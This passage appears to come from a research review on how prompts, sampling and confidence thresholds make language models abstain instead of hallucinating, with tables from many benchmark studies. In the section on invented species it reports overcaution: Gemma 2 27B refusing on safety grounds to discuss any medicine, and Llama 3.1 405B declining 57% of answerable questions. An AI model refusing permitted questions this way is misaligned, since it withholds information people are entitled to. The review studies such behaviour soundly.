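Other explanations are guesses. Models may have learned different meanings for "sure" and "truly don't know", or some may treat any mention of "I don't know" as a hint that it is the expected reply. A small model might also copy the answer template, which in *I-CALM* includes a line for a best guess after an abstention. Copying cannot fully explain Llama's collapse, because Llama answered 45% of the questions under the full prompt, which contains the same line. Claude Sonnet 4.6's resistance to forced answers may come from Anthropic's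 practice of training on written principles, but this is also a guess, since outsiders cannot train the same model without them.

### Why a closed model needs retesting

A new version of a model can be more or less willing than its predecessor to answer when unsure. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose by 4 points. A stern prompt written to reduce Sol's guessing could make Astra decline questions it would otherwise answer correctly.

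Claude's rate rose instead. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 72.6% for Fable 5.1, which attempted 93.4% of the questions. Wrong answers rose by less, from about 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions, while accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. Right and wrong answers increased equally, and the overall score on the test stayed level. For a user who loses more from an error than from a missing answer, Fable 5.1 was still the worse version under that prompt.

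Smaller revisions can also matter. Artificial Analysis measured 22% for one release of Grok 4.20 and 17% for a second version of that release.

A developer can also change how an interface handles requests without changing the model's name. For example, Anthropic's interface for Claude Fable 5 can pass requests that trigger its safety checks to Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this in about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. An added instruction tuned for Fable 5 then goes to a model it wasn't tuned for. Testers should record which model answered each question and score the rerouted replies separately.

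Developers' own figures can't replace testing. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that within hours OpenAI changed the hallucination rate in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2%, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate. Both figures for Astra are far below the 51% on AA-Omniscience, so a hallucination rate means little without the questions, prompt and formula used to produce it.

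If a developer offers dated versions of a model, using one reduces the risk that the model changes unnoticed. The identifier Xiao used for GPT-5.4 included the date 5 March 2026, but the one for Gemini 3 Flash had no date. Developers eventually retire dated versions too, and the prompt then has to work on a successor.

A simple check is to rerun a fixed set of questions at regular intervals with the same prompt and effort setting. With 200 questions, the 95% margin for a change in coverage is about 9 points even if the tester treats the two runs as independent, so the check would detect a fall from 70% to 60%. Changes in targeting are harder to detect. For a prompt like A in the invented example, the margin for a change in J is about ±0.07 with 1,000 questions, and each check needs a new forced-answer pass because the new version may answer different questions correctly. If coverage has changed,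 the tester should compare the old addition with no addition before starting another search, since the new version may no longer need it.

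## How much does refusal vary with the subject of the question?

How often a model refuses can vary widely with the subject. For example, *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3 Sonnet accepted 11% of invented medicines as real but 94% of invented bacteria.

That gap describes how the model behaves without any added instruction. It does not show whether an instruction to abstain would help more with bacteria than with medicines. To find out, a tester has to run the same questions with and without the instruction and compare the change in each subject. Most published comparisons between subjects use only one prompt.

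### Professional knowledge

When AA-Omniscience came out in November 2025, it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain for science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues found that no model led in all six. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science but sixteenth overall.

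These rankings use the index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a model can lead a domain by having more knowledge or by guessing less. Grok 4 probably leads its two domains more because of its knowledge. Over the whole test, it tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but it gave a wrong answer to 64% of the questions it did not get right.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current edition overall but may not lead every domain, since Grok 4 led two domains at launch without leading overall. Artificial Analysis presents the domain results as a colour chart, scaled separately for each domain from the worst model to the best. The chart shows which models are relatively strong in law, but not whether a given model guesses more in law than in health, which a prompt writer needs to know.

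An experiment in *I-CALM* suggests why the same instruction might work differently across subjects. GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, answered 7,870 multiple-choice questions in nine subjects and stated its confidence each time. It got about 81% of the biology questions right but only 39% of the law questions. Depending on the wording of the prompt, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 12 to 14 percentage points in biology, 44 to 47 in law and 47 to 49 in engineering. With accuracy so low in law, a gap that large must be mostly overconfidence. An instruction to answer only when at least 75% sure would therefore leave far more wrong answers in law than in biology, although the experiment did not test one.

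### Invented species, medicines and packages

Bang and colleagues made up 2,000 names for each of four kinds of thing by recombining words from real names, as in the animal "Penapis lusitanica". They asked 13 models from 2024 about them in ordinary words, with no instruction about abstaining. These are the shares of invented things that six of the models treated as real:

| | Medicines | Animals | Plants | Bacteria |
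|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 9% | 11% | 14% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 21% | 19% | 71% | 81% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 11% | 62% | 76% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 68% | 82% | 91% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 78% | 76% | 90% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96% | 74% | 96% | 98% |

The ranking of the models changes most between medicines and the other three groups. Gemma 2 27B shared first place on medicines but came twelfth on animals. It refused, on safety grounds, to discuss any medicine, real or invented, and had not recognised which ones were invented. Claude 3 Sonnet fell from fifth place on medicines to tenth on bacteria. Some of its replies were hedged. For instance, it described one invented plant as native to Mexico and added that this was about all it could confidently say.

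Llama 3.1 405B did well in every group, but it was also very cautious. In a separate test, it declined 57% of questions with answers in Wikipedia, whereas GPT-4o declined 4%. Bang and colleagues did not pair each invented species with a real one, so their results cannot show how much of Llama's success came from recognising invented names.

Models were much less likely to accept invented businesses, events and product brands than invented species and medicines. Claude 3 Haiku accepted 10% of the first group and 69% of the second. One possible reason is that most real species are obscure and have regular Latin names, so an unfamiliar name is weak evidence that a species is invented.

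Refusal varies similarly across software requests. Programmers install packages from public registries such as npm for JavaScript, crates.io for Rust and PyPI for Python. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) asked 17 open models to write code with packages and other components that do not exist. The table gives the share of requests for which the models used the invented item, including replies that first warned it might not exist.

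| Invented item | All 17 models | Five largest models |
|---|---|---|
| npm packages | 94% | 87% |
| Rust crates | 87% | 84% |
| C header files | 76% | 68% |
| Go modules | 63% | 50% |
| PyPI modules | 63% | 50% |
| Java APIs | 33% | 15% |

One request asked for help with a nonexistent npm package, "dotenv-vault-lite", and 16 of the 17 models answered as if it existed. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Such errors are dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to accept.

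Each category contained only 6 to 20 requests, so the difference between npm and Rust may be due to chance. The gap between npm and Java is much larger and also appears in the biggest models. Dasu and colleagues tested no closed models, which may have a different pattern.

The phrasing of a request also mattered. Models fell for 64% of impossible requests presented as work on internal documentation, but 43% of those from someone who said they were learning the language. Part of an apparent difference between two subjects could therefore come from how people in each field phrase their requests. The choice of request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of model explained 15%.

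The models wrongly refused only 1 of 1,547 matched requests that were possible to fulfil. They could have become much more cautious, but the experiment did not test whether an added instruction would make them so.

### What an added instruction changes

The comparison of popular and rare facts in *I-CALM* does measure the effect of a prompt addition. It divides PopQA into thirds by how many people view the Wikipedia page of the thing the question asks for, and compares the top third with the bottom third. The starting prompt asks for a confidence and announces +1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The full prompt adds 0.4 points for "I don't know" and the five norms. These are the results for GPT-5 mini, some of them calculated from the published changes and point totals:

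| | Popular facts | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| False-answer rate, starting prompt | 34% | 65% |
| False-answer rate, full prompt | 23% | 53% |
| Coverage, starting prompt | 87% | 83% |
| Coverage, full prompt | 64% | 48% |
| J, starting prompt | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| J, full prompt | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The additions improved J by about the same amount in both groups and lowered the false-answer rate by 11 or 12 points. They also made the model decline more of the rare questions, including more that it would have answered correctly. Over half of its remaining answers about rare facts were still wrong.

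Under the announced scoring, the full prompt beat always saying "I don't know" only on popular facts. It earned about 2,331 points on popular facts and 845 on rare ones, while always saying "I don't know" would have earned about 1,902 on each. A single score for all of PopQA hides this difference.

For GPT-4o mini, by contrast, the additions lowered the false-answer rate by 5 points on popular facts and 8 on rare ones, and the final J was higher on rare facts (0.57) than on popular ones (0.39). The comparison includes no margins of error for J, so only the larger differences deserve much weight.

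Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five stronger models on medical questions in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*. They removed the correct option from half of 500 MedQA questions, which come from US medical licensing exams, and told the models to abstain if no option was appropriate. They then repeated the test with a safety prompt that encouraged abstention more strongly. They also used 861 conversations from HealthBench, a set of realistic health queries, and 191 queries that doctors had written to provoke unsafe advice. The table shows how often each model answered when it should instead have abstained, asked for details, refused or sent the patient for care, with and without the safety prompt.

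| | MedQA, no correct option | HealthBench | Provocative queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

The safety prompt helped every model on every kind of question, but on average the models still answered 48% of the MedQA questions that had no correct option. The result was almost the same on AfriMed-QA, a second set of exam questions. Four of the models lost an average of only 1 point of accuracy on the intact questions from the two exams. Grok 3 improved the most but lost more accuracy, so part of its improvement came from becoming more reluctant to answer in general.

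Even within medicine, both the effect and the models' readiness to answer depend on the kind of question. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 7 points on MedQA and 15 on the provocative queries, while Grok 3 improved by 46 and 14. The scores on the provocative queries mix abstention with safety refusal, because the right response to some of them is to decline an unsafe request. In HealthBench, the models answered too readily in 73% to 96% of conversations that lacked important details but contained no sign of danger, compared with 5% to 36% when the case looked urgent.

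Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, also removed correct options, mainly from maths questions. GPT-5-mini was told to abstain if no option was valid, but it still chose one on 14% of the maths questions and 47% of questions from a set covering many subjects. For the open model Qwen3-8B, the figures were 11% and 40%. These gaps can't be attributed to subject alone, because the maths questions originally had ten options and the others had four. A missing answer may also be easier to notice in maths, where a model can work out the result and look for it among the options.

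The comparison of instructions covers only maths questions that the model being tested had reliably solved when the right option was present. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31% of these questions when the prompt gave only the scoring, 33% when it also gave general advice about uncertainty, and 9% when it mentioned that there might be no valid option. All six models compared did best with that last warning. This suggests that a subject-specific prompt should name the faults common in questions on that subject, but the comparison included no answerable questions to test whether the warning also made models abstain too often.

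### One prompt for a mixture of subjects

Suppose an application receives medical and legal questions, and its model is more cautious about medicine by default. The test set has 500 questions on each subject, and if the model had to answer them all, it would get 300 right and 200 wrong in each. The tester compares three prompts, giving 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

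| Prompt | Medicine: right, wrong | Law: right, wrong | Medicine score | Law score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 270, 50 | 300, 180 | 170 | −60 | 110 |
| Medium | 190, 30 | 285, 110 | 130 | 65 | **195** |
| Strict | 40, 10 | 255, 50 | 20 | 155 | 175 |

The medium prompt scores highest on the mixed set, although it is not the best for either subject. With it, the model withholds 110 right answers in medicine, compared with 30 under the mild prompt, and gives 110 wrong answers in law, compared with 50 under the strict prompt. Using the mild prompt for medicine and the strict one for law would score 325.

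Which prompt has the highest total also depends on the mix of subjects in the test set. If 800 of the 1,000 questions were medical, it would be the mild prompt, and if 800 were legal, it would be the strict one. A tester who does not know what users will ask may therefore choose the wrong prompt even with a large test set.

Mixing subjects can also make a model's targeting look better than it is. Suppose a model would get 80% of the questions wrong in one subject and 20% in another. It abstains at random on 80% of the questions in the first subject and 20% in the second. J is 0 within each subject but 0.36 on an equal mixture of the two, because the model abstains more in the subject where it makes more errors. This helps someone who asks about both subjects, but someone who asks about only one gets no more benefit than from random refusal.

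### A separate prompt for each subject

A tester could remedy this by choosing a prompt for each subject, but would need many more questions. If the tester divides 1,000 questions among six subjects, each gets about 167. For a prompt like A in the earlier invented example, the 95% margin on J would grow from ±0.05 to about ±0.13. A search would also be more likely to select a prompt that scored well by luck. Keeping 1,000 questions per subject takes 6,000 in all, as well as six searches and six sets of checks whenever the developer changes the model.

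Ready-made tests seldom have enough questions to compare refusal rates between subjects. Jackson and colleagues published 600 questions, 10% of their original set, with about 100 per domain and 14 per topic. They warn that results for single domains or topics from this public set are unreliable.

Using a separate prompt for each subject also requires sorting the questions before the model answers them. In the medical and legal example, if the sorter sent a random 10% of the questions in each subject to the wrong prompt, the two prompts would still score about 289, and they would beat the single medium prompt until the error rate reached about 36%. Real sorting errors, however, would mostly involve questions that belong to both subjects, such as a patient's right to see medical records, and perhaps neither prompt suits those.

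The popularity measure in *I-CALM* is useful, but it is based on each question's answer, so nobody can use it to sort questions before knowing their answers. Subject labels are easier to assign but can hide large differences, like the one between npm packages and Java APIs.

An application that handles only one subject doesn't need to sort questions by subject and can use test questions from that subject alone. For a broader application, it seems sensible to start with one prompt, report its results separately for each subject, and write a second prompt only where the difference is clearly larger than chance. A simpler option is to keep one prompt and insert the name of the subject. The AA-Omniscience prompt already includes each question's topic and category, but Jackson and colleagues did not test whether that line changes how often models abstain.

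## What can a prompt not change?

Separate prompts for medicine and law can each set a suitable rate of abstention, but the model may still decline the wrong questions within each subject. To decline the right ones, it must have lower confidence in its wrong answers than in its correct ones.

Suppose a model is 95% sure of a wrong birthday for one person and 80% sure of the right birthday for another. If the prompt tells it to answer only when it is at least 75% sure, it gives both dates. At 90% it gives only the wrong one, and at 99% it gives neither. No threshold makes it give only the right date, unless the prompt also makes the model less sure of the wrong date or surer of the right one.

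Moving the threshold is much easier. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the open model Gemma 3 27B abstained more often as the prompt required more confidence. The wording still mattered, because when the prompt required 100% confidence, only 13 of 20 paraphrases made the model abstain on more than 80% of the questions.

### More caution, similar targeting

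Pan and colleagues tested whether more cautious prompts also improve targeting. They gave each model four prompts on SimpleQA. Each prompt had its own instruction about when to answer and ten worked examples, of which none, one, four or six ended in "UNANSWERED". The table shows how much the refusal rate and the Refusal Index varied across the four prompts, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean.

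| Model | Variation in refusal rate | Variation in Refusal Index | Change in index, least to most refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-123B | 0.35 | 0.04 | +6% |
| Qwen3-235B (apparently misprinted as "Qwen2-35B") | 0.47 | 0.09 | −19% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.17 | 0.03 | −7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.07 | +14% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.76 | 0.23 | +42% |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.09 | +7% |

The refusal rate varied about four times as much as the index. The index rose for three models and fell for two, so asking for caution had no consistent effect on targeting.

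Only Gemma 3 12B's index moved noticeably, which could mean that the stricter prompts improved its targeting. But Gemma declined few questions, and its reported index lies outside its confidence interval, so the change may be noise. The study also covered closed models, but all five models in the table are open.

Other experiments show a similar pattern. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested models that answer questions about what a robot has seen. Adding an instruction about abstaining raised the share of unanswerable questions they declined from 28.6% to 75.9%, but the share of abstentions that were warranted fell from 76.9% to 56.8%, and overall accuracy stayed near 60%. These figures imply that the models declined about 9% of the answerable questions without the instruction and 58% with it. J, the difference between the two decline rates, therefore went from about 0.20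 to 0.18.

*Dr. No* (2026), which studies questions about images, calls this kind of prompting a "coarse global control". On one of its test sets, the prompt greatly improved results on unanswerable questions but made accuracy on answerable ones collapse. Worked examples can have the same effect. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), a prompt with negative examples made a small Qwen model abstain more often both when it should and when it should not.

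### Differences that remain between models

The choice of model seems to affect targeting more than caution does. Pan and colleagues found that a model's family predicted its Refusal Index better than its size, accuracy or refusal rate did. Both Claude models they tested scored 0.52, the highest of the 16 models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.28 and 0.27, although they answered 34% and 13% of the questions correctly. Qwen3-32B scored 0.34 whether or not it reasoned before answering.

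The copula gives a rough idea of what these scores mean for a model that would get half of 1,000 questions wrong and a prompt that makes it decline half of them. With an index of 0.52, about 340 of the 500 abstentions would prevent an error and 160 would withhold a right answer. With an index of 0.12, the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the split would be about 270 to 230, not much better than chance.

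The evidence about model families is limited, since most include only two of the tested models, all from 2025 or earlier. Scores also varied within families. GLM-4.5 scored 0.30 and its smaller version 0.15, and the Qwen models ranged from 0.33 to 0.49. The results are better evidence that models differ than that a company's next model will do well.

Targeting also depends on the task. For five open models, the average index was 0.48 on questions drawn from Wikipedia. It fell to 0.32 when half the questions came with a text that lacked the answer, and to 0.24 when half came with texts that contradicted one another. A model could have scored well by abstaining whenever it saw a text, so the low scores suggest that the models often took a supplied text as a reason to answer. Mistral-Large was an exception, scoring 0.52 with texts that lacked the answer and 0.50 on the Wikipedia questions.

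### Whether a fuller prompt improves the ranking

The prompts in Pan and colleagues' study mainly varied the amount of caution. The full *I-CALM* prompt has a better chance of changing the ranking itself because it also asks for a confidence, announces points and adds norms. These are the PopQA results for it and for the simpler method of keeping only the answers with the highest stated confidence, at equal coverage:

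| | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, both methods | 56% | 71% | 45% |
| J, full prompt | 0.444 | 0.380 | 0.490 |
| J, stated confidence | 0.482 | 0.328 | 0.275 |
| False-answer rate, full prompt | 35.5% | 32.2% | 51.5% |
| False-answer rate, stated confidence | 32.3% | 33.0% | 57.1% |

On SimpleQA Verified, the simpler method again beat the full prompt only on GPT-5 mini, where J was 0.225 with the simpler method and 0.108 with the full prompt. The full prompt did better on Llama (0.273 against 0.061) and slightly better on Gemini (0.092 against 0.084). *I-CALM* reports an average improvement of 28.7% on PopQA, but this combines a 78% gain for Llama, a 16% gain for Gemini and an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini.

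Part of the full prompt's gain in J comes from worse forced guesses, which inflate the measure. With those guesses counted, Llama got about 30% of all questions right with the simpler method and 27% with the full prompt. If both methods used the simpler method's totals, the full prompt's advantage in J would shrink from 0.215 to about 0.12 on Llama and from 0.05 to about 0.02 on Gemini. Its deficit on GPT-5 mini would grow from 0.04 to about 0.07.

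The false-answer rates avoid this problem because they do not depend on the forced guesses. They clearly improved only for Llama, which gave about 360 fewer wrong answers among some 6,400. Llama was also the easiest model to improve, since its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 56 percentage points on average.

A comparison of J at different coverages can mislead even more. For GPT-5 mini, *I-CALM* plots the false-answer rate against the abstention rate under every version of the prompt, and the points lie near a single curve. This is what one would expect if the versions mostly changed the operating point. Fitting the copula to three of them gives a rough estimate of how much the targeting changed:

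| Prompt for GPT-5 mini | Coverage | J | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence request, +1 and −1 points | 85% | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| The same, with 0.4 points for abstaining | 69% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| The same, with norms as well | 56% | 0.44 | 0.64 |

J more than doubled, while the index rose by only 0.06. If GPT-5 mini had moved along the first prompt's curve until it declined as many questions as it did under the third, J would have reached about 0.40. The change in operating point therefore accounts for roughly four-fifths of the increase in J. The norms raised J but did not change the index.

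The full prompt looks better with rewards of 0.2 or 0.8 points for abstaining, where the index is about 0.73, compared with 0.65 or less for rewards of 0.4 and 0.6. It is not obvious why the lowest and highest rewards would improve targeting most. The model's forced answers were also worse in those two versions, so about 58% of all its answers were wrong, compared with 55% or 56% in the others. Some of the apparent improvement may again come from bad guesses.

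Pan and colleagues' results show that asking for more or less caution barely changes targeting in most of the open models in their table. They do not rule out that a different type of prompt could improve it. *I-CALM* reports such an improvement, but it is clear only for a small model whose stated confidence was a poor guide to whether its answers were correct. With GPT-5 mini, a user would have done better to ask the model for its confidence and apply the threshold outside the model.

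### Abstention triggered by the answer options

A prompt can also make a model abstain for reasons that have little to do with what it knows. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models logic problems in which a conclusion was either true or false, then added "Unknown" as a third option, although it was never the correct answer.

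On average, the models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of the problems, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4-nano was affected most. On one of the two problem sets, it abstained 69% of the time and its accuracy dropped from 62% to 23%. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the same option never lowered accuracy by more than about 4 points.

The wording of the "Unknown" option hardly mattered, since the models chose "Triangular" or "Cerulean" almost as often when the researchers substituted those words. One reply included the explanation that the model would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The abstentions were also fairly stable. In three repeated runs, the models abstained every time on 66% of the problems on which they had first abstained.

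Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and asked those problems again. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so they could have solved some of the problems but not all. If they guessed whenever they could not find the answer, they solved only about a third and got half the rest right by luck.

Without the option to abstain, the models got about 79% of all the problems right. With it, about 91% of the answers they gave were right, so they had mostly answered the easier problems. Whether abstaining on the others was a mistake depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a model has a 66% chance of being right, abstaining is the better choice once the penalty for a wrong answer is about twice the reward for a right one.

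Many of these abstentions may be faulty reasoning rather than admitted ignorance. In a logic problem, "Unknown" can mean that the premises do not settle the conclusion, and adding that option suggests that some problems are like this. When asked why they had abstained, the models gave the problem as the reason, rather than their own ability, in at least 94.6% of cases. Ling and colleagues see this as a failure of self-knowledge, but it could also happen if a model failed to find a proof and wrongly concluded that none existed.

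Their analysis of the models' written reasoning provides stronger evidence that the "Unknown" option overrides answers. In 40.6% of the unnecessary abstentions, a separate classifier found that the reasoning had reached the correct conclusion before the model chose "Unknown". The classifier made many mistakes, so the exact share is uncertain.

The effect was weaker in larger instruction-trained versions of Gemma 4, so it may matter less in the strongest current models. It is also less predictable on multiple-choice questions than these results suggest. *CLEAR* (2026) added "I don't know" to the options of medical questions and found inconsistent, often illogical changes across 17 models. A tester who adds an option for abstaining should therefore compare that prompt with one that gives the same permission in a sentence.

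### Confident errors

Caution cannot remove an error like the wrong birthday given with 95% confidence without a heavy loss of right answers. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies such errors in small and medium-sized open models. It defines a delusion as a wrong answer in which the model's confidence is higher than its average confidence in its right answers.

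The researchers measured confidence by the probabilities of the answer's tokens, by how often the model repeated the answer when asked again, and by the model's stated certainty. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, about 26% of errors counted as delusions (confident errors) by token probability and 20% by repetition. By stated certainty, the share was 62% or 69%, depending on how the researchers asked. Someone who can only ask a closed model for its confidence may therefore see far more confident errors than repeated answers would suggest.

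Xu and colleagues then tried six prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees. One told Llama to reply "I don't know" if it had any doubt that its answer could be wrong. With this prompt, Llama declined 52% of the questions it had got wrong with ordinary confidence but only 24% of those it had answered with a confident error. Under the prompt with the most refusals, the figures were 70% and 40%. The paper prints identical text for that prompt and another with much lower refusal rates, so the wording that produced the 70% and 40% is uncertain. On a second set of questions, Llama and two other models declined questions with confident errors less often than those with ordinary errors under all six prompts.

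This result follows partly from the definition of confident errors, which are those the model is more confident in than its average right answer. If a model uses its confidence to decide when to abstain, it should abstain on these errors less often. This also limits what a prompt can do, because a confidence threshold high enough to exclude these errors would exclude many right answers too.

Asking the models to reconsider did not solve the problem. When Xu and colleagues showed the models their earlier answers and invited corrections, the models kept their confident errors more often than their ordinary ones.

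A larger model made fewer confident errors, but they remained a similar share of its mistakes. With confidence measured by token probabilities, confident errors made up 8.3% of all TriviaQA answers from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 5.8% from the 72-billion one. As a share of errors, they went from 21% to 23%. These percentages may not apply to closed models, which the experiments on refusal did not include.

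### Recognising an impossible question and answering it

Some models have a usable signal that a question has no answer but answer it anyway. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, tested 11 open models on maths and programming questions that break a formal rule. For example, they asked for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, and a model could reply "0".

Du and Hu looked at the models' activations before the first word of the reply. They could separate impossible questions from matched possible ones using a single direction in those activations. When they compared one question of each kind, the impossible one scored higher along that direction about 94% of the time. Yet the models whose replies they examined closely almost never refused explicitly with phrases such as "I cannot" or "I do not know".

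The models may still have acknowledged the problem in some replies. A reply can correctly state that a cotangent is undefined without using refusal language, and Du and Hu count such replies separately. They also found that the signal was almost unrelated to the direction that controls safety refusals. Training a model to decline harmful requests may therefore do little to make it reject impossible ones.

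In four models, adding or subtracting the signal during generation could change whether the reply treated a question as invalid, but the effect varied widely. In the best cases, the share of replies that changed was 33 to 52 percentage points higher than with a random direction. This suggests that the signal can influence the answer but often does not.

An added instruction might help here, because the model already has the information it needs. Du and Hu did not test this, but Kim and Jung greatly reduced Gemini 3.0 Flash's wrong choices by warning it that a maths question might have no valid option. A prompt writer should probably try specifically telling the model to check whether the question is possible before concluding that it cannot recognise the fault.

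The same approach is less promising for missing knowledge. Du and Hu's results are clearest for broken formal rules, and steering had a weaker effect on questions that a supplied passage didn't answer. An invented birthday breaks no rule the model could check, and even a model's activations can look the same for some errors as for facts it knows.

### Facts the model lacks

Better abstention does not change what the model knows. Across the three prompts compared above, the share of PopQA questions that GPT-5 mini would get wrong if it had to answer stayed at about 55%, while coverage fell from 85% to 56%. *I-CALM* presents its method as a way to choose which answers to show, not to increase the model's knowledge.

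An instruction can sometimes help a model work out the answer to a maths problem, as the searches for better prompts showed, because the problem contains the information the model needs. But rewording a request for a fact such as a birthday can at best help the model recall something it already learned, unless the prompt supplies the date or the model can look it up.

Even perfect refusal would not give the user more correct answers. Under the plain prompt, GPT-5 mini correctly answered about 127 of the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified. If a prompt made it decline exactly the questions it would get wrong, the user would still receive only those 127 or so answers and about 873 abstentions.

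## What other means are there, with and without the weights?

Users who cannot change a closed model's weights can still ask each question several times, withhold answers that look weak, connect the model to a search engine or switch to another model. If prompting is the main way to reduce hallucinations when the weights are closed, it should compare well with these alternatives.

### Asking the same question several times

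A model that is guessing often gives a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes two ways to turn this into a score. Both start by collecting several replies to one question and finding the most common answer. The first score is the share of replies that give this answer. For the second, each reply also includes the model's confidence in its answer, and the score is the average confidence among the replies that give the most common answer.

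Suppose a model gives five answers: 3 July (90% confidence), 3 July (80%), 15 June (90%), 3 July (70%) and 1 January (60%). The first score is 60% and the second is 80%. A program that withholds answers scoring below 75% would block 3 July under the first score and show it under the second.

Longer answers rarely match word for word, so a widely used variant called semantic entropy groups the replies by meaning. If p_j is the share of replies in group j, then

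semantic entropy = −Σ p_j ln p_j

This is 0 when all the replies agree, 0.95 for the five birthdays above, and 1.61 if all five differ. A second model has to do the grouping.

Sampling needs only the text of the replies, so it works on any closed model, but the user pays for every reply. Where a developer has removed the temperature setting, users have to accept however much the replies vary by default. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a model can state its confidence along with its answer at little extra cost.

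The method has worked fairly well on open models. In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) withheld the quarter of a Llama 2 chat model's TriviaQA answers that had the highest semantic entropy. Accuracy rose from 84.4% on all the answers to 92.6% on the rest. By these figures, of the 25 answers withheld per 100 questions, about 10 were wrong and 15 were right, which gives a J of about 0.47.

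Counting words such as "perhaps" in the replies was almost useless for finding wrong answers to the same questions, but it identified about half of the questions that had no answer. On school maths problems, neither method did much better than chance.

Sampling also misses errors that the model repeats. If the model gives the same wrong birthday five times, the semantic entropy is 0. Even so, when Xu and colleagues tested a small Llama model, judging confidence by how often the model repeated an answer left fewer confident errors than relying on the certainty it stated.

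### Thresholds outside the model

A program can also withhold every answer whose stated confidence is below a cut-off. The cut-off should be based on test questions, because models' stated confidence tends to be too high. If answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right only 60% of the time, the number is misleading but may still be useful for ranking the answers.

Prompts can ask for confidence in different ways. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a version in which the model lists several candidate answers and gives each a probability. Another version adds "None of the above" and requires the probabilities to add up to 1. A model asked for a birthday then has to divide its confidence among the possible dates, which may reduce overconfidence.

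Wang and Zhang compared 24 black-box methods on four models and four sets of test questions. No method was best on every model and question set. Methods that compared several possible answers or combined different signals, such as sampling and stated confidence, generally did well.

With an outside threshold, the user can collect the answers once and apply a strict cut-off to medical questions and a loose one to trivia, whereas each new instruction to abstain requires new replies. A threshold also uses the stated confidence consistently, which the models that Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested did not. However, it beat the full *I-CALM* prompt on only one of three models.

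Token probabilities would allow a similar threshold without asking the model anything more, but many commercial interfaces do not return them. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) compared these probabilities with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. They trained the probes to predict wrong answers to quiz questions. In the five largest of their seven small open models, the probability of the answer's tokens was a better predictor than the probe.

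### A check that blocks weak answers

A more elaborate system combines an instruction with an outside check. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, built one for questions that come with a text. The check uses three scores from 0 to 1: agreement among three replies (A), similarity to the reply when the question is reworded (P), and the share of the reply's content words that appear in the supplied text (C). From these it calculates

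S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

and replaces the reply with an abstention if S is above 0.55. This takes at least four replies per question.

The main test had only 50 questions, ten in each of five groups: answerable questions, unanswerable questions, questions with conflicting sources, questions with a related text that lacked the answer, and questions with pressure to answer confidently. The table shows how often each system answered correctly or correctly abstained.

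| | No safeguard | Instruction only | Check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 98% | 80% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 98% | 82% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 94% | 76% | 96% |

Hintsanen concludes that reducing hallucination to near zero required both the instruction and the check. The figures support this weakly at best, because the instruction alone eliminated hallucinations on two of the three models, and adding the check improved the result by only one question, on GPT-3.5-turbo.

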